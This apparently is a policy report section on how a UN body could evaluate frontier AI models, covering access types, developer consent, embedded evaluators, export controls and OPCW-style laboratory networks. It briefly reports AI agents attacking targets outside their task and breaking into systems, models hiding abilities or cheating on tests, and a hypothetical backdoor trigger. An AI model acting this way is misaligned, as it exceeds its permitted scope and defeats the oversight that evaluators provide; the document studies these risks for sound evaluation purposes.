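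The UN's immunity would also worry developers. If a UN employee leaked an unreleased model, the developer could not sue the UN in an ordinary court. It could ask for an arbitration clause in its agreement with the UN, as many UN suppliers do, but it could recover only as much as the UN could pay. A copied model could be worth billions of dollars, and a team with a budget of $33 million could not pay that much and probably could not insure against the loss.

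On the other hand, immunity protects the UN's files from search and seizure. A developer might be more willing to lend its model to a body whose records no single government could demand, and the evaluators would have some protection from a government that wanted to suppress their findings.

The UN could keep these advantages and still compensate people outside the test. Before the first test, it could buy insurance, set aside a reserve and agree to independent arbitration of claims from anyone whose systems its agents had damaged. An insurer would probably ask to inspect the containment measures first, which would give the team an outside check on its safety. If no insurer would cover a test, the team would have a strong reason to make it safer or leave it to a body that could bear the loss.

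## Whether developers and their governments would grant access

Even with money, engineers and insurance, a UN team could test an unreleased model only if the developer let it. The developer would also decide how much access to give, and its home government could forbid access that the developer was willing to grant.

### Six kinds of access

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains unknown |
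|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model treats ordinary users, and whether its protections hold in a given language | What the model could do without them; anything about a model not yet on sale |
| A version with protections switched off | Which dangerous tasks the model can carry out | How well the protections work on the product; whether more training would bring out further skills |
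| Permission to train it further | What a determined user could turn the model into; whether it was hiding an ability | Why it behaves as it does; what different training data would have brought out |
| Reasoning records and logs | Whether the model noticed that it was in a test; how it behaved in the company's own use | Whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the model's actions; anything nobody recorded |
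| The parameters (or weights), under secure conditions | What happens inside the model as it works | Whether the company is running the same version; how the model came to be this way |
| Facts about training | Whether test questions were in the data; whether training rewarded cheating | What the finished model can do, unless the tester also runs it |

A tester often needs several kinds of access at once. If a model does badly on a biology test, further training might reveal an ability it had been hiding, and its reasoning records might show why it held back.

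Researchers usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box access" to mean a limited view of the model's internals and permission to train it further. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses it to mean access to logs, instructions and records of an agent's actions, with no view of the internals. A developer could promise "grey-box access" and mean either, so a UN body should insist on an agreement that lists everything the developer will provide.

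### Why outputs alone are not enough

A model's outputs are enough to prove that it can do something. When Claude Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's simulated network, nobody needed to look inside the model to believe the result. A model's failure to do something is much harder to interpret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that evaluators can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Usage limits on the public product may also prevent them from repeating a test often enough to get a reliable result.

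Suppose someone has trained a model to write faulty code whenever a prompt contains a particular sequence of five tokens. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>25</sup> possible sequences, so a tester who tried a million a day would have almost no chance of finding the right one. With access to the training data, the tester could instead search it for the examples that taught the model this behaviour.

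Some of an evaluator's questions are about the company more than the model. In early 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It gave METR unpublished material to check the argument, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR did not show that the risk was high. An evaluator who could only chat with the model could hardly have judged the company's argument.

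Most outside evaluators still see only a model's outputs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A UN body could expect the same limit, because *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* gives an external regulator as its typical example of an investigator who needs the developer's cooperation to see more than outputs.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers reply that each additional tester is another way their secrets could leak. Someone who copies the parameters has the whole model. Reasoning records are valuable too, because a competitor can train its own model on them. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its models from ordinary customers since 2024, partly for this reason. Facts about training are the hardest to protect, because evaluators will still know them after the testing ends.

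Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with AI companies' past dealings with evaluators, who said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new training method might make a model much better at programming and also teach it to cheat on tests. To assess that risk, an evaluator would need to see the method, which would also be valuable to competitors.

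*Frontier AI Auditing* describes two partial solutions, clean rooms and clean teams. A clean room is an isolated environment where evaluators can examine sensitive material with less risk of it getting out. A clean team is a group who see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. A UN body could adopt both fairly easily, since it has no products. These measures would stop people from taking files, but people would still remember what they had read.

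The security objection has some merit, because even experienced testers have had trouble, and a new UN laboratory would start with much less experience. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in a cyber test, which covered seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately turned internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off, and it describes both settings as central to what happened. On 1 October 2026, it described how it had tightened security and what work remained.

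The objection is weaker when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the testers cannot copy it and the developer can cut the connection if something goes wrong. The main remaining risks come from what the testers learn and what the model does during the test, and a developer could reasonably ask to inspect the UN's safeguards against both.

### Why the existing testers get in

Developers have given some outside testers access to their models for years, mostly without any legal duty to do so. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In August 2024, it and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government's testing institute that covered models before and after release. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given early versions of its o3 model to both the US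 and British institutes. The US institute tested the model's cyber and biological abilities, and the British institute's tests also covered chemistry.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much access a foreign government body can get. The institute tested the model before release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so turning them off does not remove refusals the model learned in training. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task by tampering with software they relied on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

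No one had asked Astra to do this, and the public version's filters might have stopped a customer from seeing it. UK AISI had built the simulation and could record everything the model did there, so it could observe the behavior without logs from OpenAI.

Developers get several things in return for this access, including knowledge they lack. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, considers outside assessment particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may not have the necessary data or expertise. It adds that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. A national institute that can consult its country's intelligence services has an obvious advantage in this work.

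Outside tests also give a developer evidence to show its critics. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models in June 2026, the company immediately cited the thousands of hours that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent testing Fable 5's safeguards. This did not stop the order, but a developer without such tests would have been in a weaker position.

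Companies probably also cooperate to protect themselves. They may hope that cooperating voluntarily will help them avoid stricter rules, and they have good reason to stay on friendly terms with governments that buy and regulate their products.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such evaluators can examine how a company trains its models and uses them internally, as well as how the finished models behave.

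By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, Reuters reported. The METR employees could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

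Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of the company's three planned tiers. At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, started at this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still ask for redactions.

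Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, was also awkward. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

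OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that the company linked it to the voluntary accord that developers had signed at the White House. The four assessors have quite different tasks:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It will sample checkpoints and training records.
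- **Apollo Research** will check whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.
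- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internals of models, will help monitor training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

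OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired described the programme as a retreat from the September pledge. They may have been biased against the company, but the published terms support them on this point, since an employee does not normally need permission to talk to a colleague. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

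Apollo did secure some useful terms. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. A UN body could ask for the same terms, because they let readers see the limits of the evidence.

A UN testing body would also need enough time on site. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another non-profit sent three researchers to investigate. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

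METR has broad access at Anthropic and a narrow assignment at OpenAI, so even an established evaluator has to negotiate with each company separately. A UN team would probably start with access equivalent to Anthropic's lowest tier. It could learn a lot from that, but it should refuse any requirement that a company approve its results before publication. Otherwise, governments relying on the results could not be sure they had seen the unfavorable ones.

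### What a UN body could use as leverage

The European Commission has a legal right to examine models, which a UN body lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient. It can demand access through the developer's usual interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

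The EU AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that put their models on the EU market. It also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and these could in principle include members of a UN team. They would be working for the Commission, on its questions and under its confidentiality rules, so they could not simply take the results back to the UN. Still, this may be the quickest way for UN evaluators to test models with legal backing, because it needs no new treaty.

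A UN body would have little market power of its own. The UN system has roughly 130,000 staff, and buying each of them a $30-a-month subscription to an AI model would cost about $47 million a year. The UN could refuse to buy from developers that didn't allow testing, but a company whose models serve hundreds of millions of people would be unlikely to disclose its secrets for a contract of that size. Member states have much larger markets, and their governments would have to be willing to use access to them as leverage on the UN's behalf.

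The UN also has no equivalent of the security relationship that helps national institutes get access. It cannot offer developers classified information about who is trying to misuse their models. Its tests in less common languages might persuade a developer to share a pre-release model with safeguards on, but probably not one with safeguards off.

Reputation would probably help more. The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission has attracted figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so companies clearly see some value in being associated with the UN. Biometric Update reports that Altman told the Security Council in September that the most important decisions about AI could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". Turning away UN testers after that would be a little embarrassing for him. But being seen to cooperate is much easier for companies than opening their systems, and Tony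 Oweke complained to Stokel-Walker that companies calling for international cooperation had failed to turn up in any meaningful way when the UN discussed AI.

The Security Council would have the most power to secure access, because its decisions can bind every member state. Its resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. It could also require states to make their developers admit UN testers. However, the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, and neither was among the first signatories of the Call for Control, which asked developers to give qualified evaluators enough access. If both governments wanted UN testing, they could order their own companies to allow it. A resolution would then be useful mainly for covering developers in other countries, including any that moved to avoid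 the rules.

Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert body on AI, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and the governments that host them control the brakes. The same companies and governments largely control access to frontier models.

### The home government as a second gatekeeper

A developer's consent may not be enough for a UN body to get access, as a US order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 showed. The order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, and led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the decision but complied.

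Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of US export controls of this kind. The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Read literally, the order would have barred everyone on a UN team in Geneva except any Americans. It would also have barred UK AISI's British staff, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards weeks earlier. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made an exception for allied testers.

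If a UN team had begun a two-week test of Mythos 5 on 8 June, it would have lost access to the model on the fifth day and could not have resumed until the end of the month. A government might also be most likely to order such a cutoff when a model has just shown a dangerous new ability, which is when other countries would most want an outside test.

A UN body could seek an exception to US export rules in advance. The rules already have standing exceptions for items that the IAEA uses in its safeguards work and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar exception for model testing would let developers share a model with the UN without applying for a licence each time. But the United States accepted the existing exceptions as part of international arrangements that it supported, whereas in September its representative rejected global governance of AI development. The United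 States could also withdraw the exception later.

China already requires companies to undergo a security assessment before they launch many public AI services, so Chinese officials have some oversight of these models before release. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to give a UN team an unreleased model without those officials' approval.

### Two equally able engineers

Suppose a UN team has two engineers of equal skill and experience, one Dutch and one Chinese. Both have the same contract and have promised to take no instructions from any government. An American developer offers the team a pre-release model with its safeguards off, but wants to approve each person who will use it, as OpenAI often does with its assessors.

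The developer would probably accept the Dutch engineer and reject her Chinese colleague. It could point out that China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services, so even an honest engineer could come under pressure. US export law would also treat the two differently. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner generally counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residence, and a licence for the Netherlands is usually much easier to get than one for China.

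Besides nationality, it matters how much control a developer has over the people it gives access to. American developers employ many foreigners and trust some of them with their most sensitive work, but they can monitor these employees, dismiss them and take them to court. The UN's immunity would make it much harder to take legal action against either engineer, so the developer might turn both away. An order like the one in June would also exclude both, however friendly the Dutch and American governments were.

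A Chinese developer might instead suspect the Dutch engineer of passing what she learned to the Americans, since her government restricts exports of chipmaking machines to China.

The promise that UN staff make would not remove these doubts. In 1997 Iraq expelled the American members of a UN weapons inspection team, accusing them of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to gather information for itself. The IAEA lets states object to individual inspectors, which makes inspections easier to accept, but states can abuse this right. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and the agency could do little except protest.

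A UN team could divide the work by type of access. Both engineers could test public products and open-weight models. For the unreleased American model, the Chinese engineer could write the tasks and agree on the marking scheme in advance, and the Dutch engineer could run them. The Chinese engineer could then check the scores and the records, with sensitive technical details removed. They would swap roles for a Chinese model, if its developer accepted the Chinese engineer.

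This is workable, but the Chinese engineer would have to take his colleague's word for what happened during the test. If he could not see enough to vouch for the result, his government would have good reason to distrust it. A UN body could reduce this problem by having an engineer from a country that both sides trust observe the test. The problem would be smaller for tests on the public product and greatest for tests that need the model's parameters or information about its training.

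### Models that need no permission

A UN team can avoid most of these negotiations by testing an open-weight model, because it can run the model, train it further and remove its protections without asking the developer. Both engineers could do this work, subject to the licence and any legal restrictions on the model. They would still lack the developer's internal logs and, usually, a full account of the training data.

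The disadvantage of open-weight models is that they are somewhat behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. On cyber tasks, AISI found that V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind.

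These estimates are a poor guide to any particular ability. UK AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, British and American government testers jointly examined the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release. CAISI (2026) reported that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models, including on UK AISI's simulated company network.

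How much the delay matters depends on the purpose of the test. A team checking whether a model will help with mobile-money fraud in Swahili loses little by using open-weight models, since fraudsters can download them too. A government that wants to know whether the newest models can be used to attack its hospitals needs to know before everyone has that ability, and a team limited to open-weight models would usually find out too late. The team would also depend on developers continuing to publish their models' parameters, which they can stop doing at any time.

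## Relying on laboratories that others run

National institutes and a few private evaluators already have the engineers, machines and agreements with developers that a UN team would lack. A UN body could use this capacity by deciding what to test and to what standard, then having another laboratory run the test. For example, it might ask a laboratory to test whether a new model helps with mobile-money fraud in Swahili, and require it to use a named version of the model, make 50 attempts at each task and keep a full record of every attempt. The IAEA already sends some samples to partner laboratories, and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons relies on outside laboratories even more.

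### Four ways to borrow

A UN body could commission a test by paying a laboratory to answer a question the UN has chosen. Some governments already get outside help of this kind. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names five research organisations whose expertise Australia used in an international testing exercise. In the United States, the government's institute agreed to develop tests with the data company Scale AI. The company said developers could take the tests once and share the results with institutes in several countries. Scale AI also sold training data to AI developers, so a UN contract with a company like it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. The Scientific Panel's mandate does not mention commissioning, so another UN body might have to sign the contract.

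Accreditation means checking that a laboratory is competent before relying on its work. The UN body would set an entrance test, repeat it regularly and drop laboratories that failed.

The UN could also receive what national institutes have already found. This would cost almost nothing and could start at once, but the institutes would decide what to test and what to pass on. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues that evaluators should share as much as possible but hold back sensitive material, such as data sets on cyber attacks and weapons. This precaution is reasonable, but it means the UN would get the least evidence about the most dangerous abilities. Biometric Update reports that governments have not settled whether they would recognise one another's evaluations.

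Finally, a UN body could have someone rerun a published test on an open-weight model, which anyone can obtain. This would fill a gap. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

Reruns of a test often differ from the original for mundane reasons. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce official results for three models on 14 benchmarks, comparing the scores answer by answer. On one benchmark, about 92% of the scores matched. On another, the scores could not be compared because the two runs had drawn different examples from the same data set. Missing records make such problems hard to trace. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports that 98% of 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge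 and reasoning, lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

### How the chemical weapons laboratories work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether states are complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors take samples at chemical plants and after alleged attacks. The OPCW sends many of these samples to national laboratories that it has designated to analyse them.

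Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions. The laboratory must be accredited to the international standard for testing laboratories and must have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests. Its grades in its three most recent tests must be three As, or two As and a B.

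In a proficiency test, participants must identify chemicals without knowing which ones the organisers added. Slides from a conference of AFAD, Türkiye's disaster and emergency agency, show that each participant receives two sets, each with a sample, a blank and a control. The blank is the same soil or water as the sample, with no target chemical in it. Participants have 15 days to report, and a laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there.

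Laboratories from rival states help run these tests. For a 2026 test on biomedical samples, the OPCW (2025) asked a British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results. A designated laboratory normally has to prove its competence again every calendar year, according to the OPCW (2026).

When inspectors bring back a real sample, the OPCW's own laboratory divides it and adds controls. The Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. The OPCW then compares their results and checks whether each laboratory analysed the controls correctly. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation does not reveal which laboratories took part.

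The controls became politically important in 2018, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, England. Russia's foreign minister said a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical agent. The OPCW answered that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample to check the other laboratories' work. An organisation without its own laboratory would have found Russia's claim much harder to answer.

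In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 states. It had temporarily suspended four of them, which meant they could not receive real samples. In August 2024 it had 30 laboratories in 25 states, with one suspended (OPCW, 2024). China, Russia and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. Laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania have all had test grades of C or below since 2024, so even laboratories in rich countries can do badly.

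The OPCW also has its own Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened in May 2023 and houses its laboratory, equipment store and training facilities. The OPCW first estimated the cost at €24.9 million (OPCW 2019). By 2021 the estimate had risen to €33.4 million, of which the OPCW had spent €30.5 million by the end of May 2023 (OPCW 2023). It also planned €1.2 million of later improvements. Fifty-seven countries, including China and the United States, gave or pledged €34.6 million together with the EU and other donors. That is a large sum for an organisation that relies on other laboratories for much of its analysis, but far less than building and staffing 29 laboratories would cost.

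### A split sample for an AI model

Two laboratories can examine the same open-weight model, because the model is a file that anyone can copy. Each laboratory computes a short code, or hash, from its file, and if the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. This is harder with a closed model, because the developer would have to freeze one version and give both laboratories access to it. To check that they have the same version, the laboratories could send it the same few hundred prompts and compare the answers, but this would detect only fairly large differences.

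They would also need to use the same tasks, prompts, tools, token limits, scoring software and number of attempts. Otherwise a difference in results might reflect a difference in method.

Hidden controls would show whether each laboratory was competent and honest. For example, the UN could remove the security flaw that a model has to exploit, making the task impossible. A laboratory that reported success would have either scored the test wrongly or made up the result. The UN could also train a model to hide an ability unless the tester uses good elicitation, and see which laboratories find it. These controls are harder to disguise than soil samples, because an experienced evaluator may recognise a well-known model from its answers. Building them would also take engineering skill.

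Even identical tests would not produce identical numbers. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a model used as a grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. In another benchmark, the difference between two setups varied by a median of 14.4 percentage points when the team reran the comparison. The UN should therefore treat two results as different only if the gap between them is larger than the variation between identical runs.

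The OPCW's method works best for open-weight models. OPCW inspectors collect samples themselves and decide which laboratories receive them, but the developer of a closed model controls access to it and can choose which laboratories may test it. An American developer might give laboratories in London and Canberra access to an unreleased model but refuse one in Beijing. The two allied laboratories could catch each other's mistakes, but their agreement would do little to persuade China.

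### The network of national institutes

Ten governments and institutions already compare their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. UK AISI lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor any UN body is a member, and no UN body appears among the participants in the network's joint exercises.

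Britain coordinates the network, according to its technology department, DSIT. Members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, eliciting abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable. A UN body could use this guidance as a first draft of its own standard.

The network has published three joint exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public benchmarks that were already too easy for leading models, because they wanted to compare methods rather than discover anything new about the model. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results:

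| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension | Method for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples and basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions only |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning |

The three teams shared their code and logs to find out why their mathematics scores differed. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they fixed these problems, the scores nearly matched. The reading scores differed by more than nine points because the American team had spent more effort on its prompts. Its higher score was therefore a better guide to what the model could do, while the British score better reflected what a casual user might get.

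Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published in February 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. It examined whether results change with the language of the test. In Swahili, for example, models sometimes included a warning but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

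The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages and used about 1,500 tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the safer of two models behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language. Grades from the two models used as graders differed from human grades about 23% and 28% of the time, and were usually too lenient when they did. A UN body that received only automated grades could therefore think an agent safer than it was.

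The United Kingdom led the part on cyber attacks and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The three teams had learned from the first exercise and agreed on common settings before they started. Each task got ten attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. Doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes. UK AISI warns that this may not hold for stronger models, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at a far higher limit.

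Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, translated material and graded answers in Swahili. The published records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model. Since Canada is a high-income country, national income does not fully explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues note that the records may be incomplete and that both countries may have chosen their roles. They found no exercise after the third, in which the United States did not take part.

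### Two laboratories with opposite results

The network's members are mostly friendly governments, so its exercises provide little evidence of how rivals would handle a disagreement. Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model and the UN asks two accredited laboratories, one American and one Chinese, to test it. The American laboratory might report that the model took over a simulated company network in 6 of 20 attempts, while the Chinese laboratory reports 0 of 20. American officials might then call the model dangerous, and Chinese officials might accuse the Americans of protecting their own companies.

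A UN body with no engineers could compare the two reports. If the Chinese laboratory had stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens and the American one at 100 million, the results would not contradict each other. If the reports described identical tests, an outside statistician could tell the UN that two laboratories measuring the same success rate would get results this far apart only about 2% of the time.

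The UN body could also advise governments to protect their networks while the dispute continued, because six apparent successes are reason for caution despite the twenty failures. But it could not say which laboratory was right. The Americans might have left a password in the network by mistake, or the Chinese might have given the model poor tools or reported dishonestly. These problems might not show up in a written report.

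Ordinary faults are common enough to make this a serious problem. In the third joint exercise, the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The published accounts of that exercise also disagree about one result. UK AISI's summary says that Model F became less accurate when testers raised the randomness setting. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report, says it was Model E. This is probably a slip, but a reader would need the underlying data to be sure which is correct.

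A third laboratory could repeat the test, and both sides might give some weight to a result from Brazil or Switzerland. But if it used the Americans' software, it might repeat their mistake, and whichever government the result went against could still question the laboratory's loyalties. The institutes in the 2024 exercise settled their disagreement by meeting weekly and reading each other's logs. Rival laboratories might refuse to do that, especially when the logs explain how to attack a network.

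### The smallest team that could settle it

Two good engineers might have found the error in the 2024 mathematics scores, but a disputed cyber attack would take more people. A team of about six could probably resolve it:

- two evaluation engineers, ideally from countries on different sides, who would rerun the tests and check each other's work;
- a cyber security specialist to judge whether the attacks were real;
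- a secure-systems engineer to keep the model contained;
- a statistician, who would also help design the hidden controls;
- a technically skilled head, who would negotiate with the laboratories and answer for the report.

The figure of six experienced specialists is a judgement, not an established minimum. At Geneva salaries, they would cost about $1.4 million a year in pay and benefits. The team's whole budget might be $4 million to $5 million if equipment, contracts and other costs took the same share as in a 50-person team.

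The team would download the model, check that all three copies matched, and run both laboratories' tests unchanged. If the American setup again produced successes and the Chinese one did not, the difference would probably be due to the setups. The engineers could then swap the prompts, tools and scoring software one at a time until the results changed. If neither setup produced a success, they would ask the American laboratory for its full logs and look for something like the forgotten password. Renting enough chips for two weeks would cost less than $30,000.

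Six people could not handle several disputes at once, and would have to borrow a biologist for a dispute about biological weapons. But between disputes they could do much of the routine work of an accreditation scheme, such as writing entrance tests and preparing controls. The OPCW keeps its own laboratory partly to do this work.

### Cheaper and quicker, but on others' terms

Cost and speed are strong arguments for borrowing laboratories. A UN body could ask the network's members for their results within weeks, while hiring 50 engineers would take years. The OPCW's experience suggests that governments will pay for their own laboratories to meet demanding standards if designation brings them prestige and a part in important investigations. A list that included laboratories from rival states might be more credible than a single UN laboratory, where every finding would depend on one group of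 people.

However, the UN would share the laboratories' problems as well as benefit from their skills. If a US order cut off foreign testers from a model, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic might have done, a UN body relying on UK AISI would lose its evidence too. It would also have received nothing new from the US centre after that centre stopped publishing its research. National institutes will keep prioritising their own governments' concerns unless someone pays them to do otherwise. Commissioning tests would help with that, but it would not give the UN access to a model that the laboratory itself could not access.

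Borrowing laboratories also does little by itself to spread testing skills. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states, yet only 24 of them have a designated laboratory for environmental samples, and none of those is in Africa. Even with the OPCW's training and its pairing of new laboratories with experienced ones, passing the tests for designation takes years of investment that many governments would rather make elsewhere.

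The same pattern could develop in AI testing. Adan and colleagues found that automated graders in the third joint exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya could have spotted the failures in Swahili, but Singapore controlled the grading tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. The UN could make both a condition of its contracts, for instance by paying a Kenyan laboratory to design, run and publish the Swahili tests.

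Testing need not be expensive. Adan and colleagues cite a study of speech recognition in two African languages by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, which took about 20 hours of chip time, or roughly $50 at $2.50 an hour. Getting access to a model before its release is much harder. None of the 12 African projects they reviewed documented access to an unreleased model.
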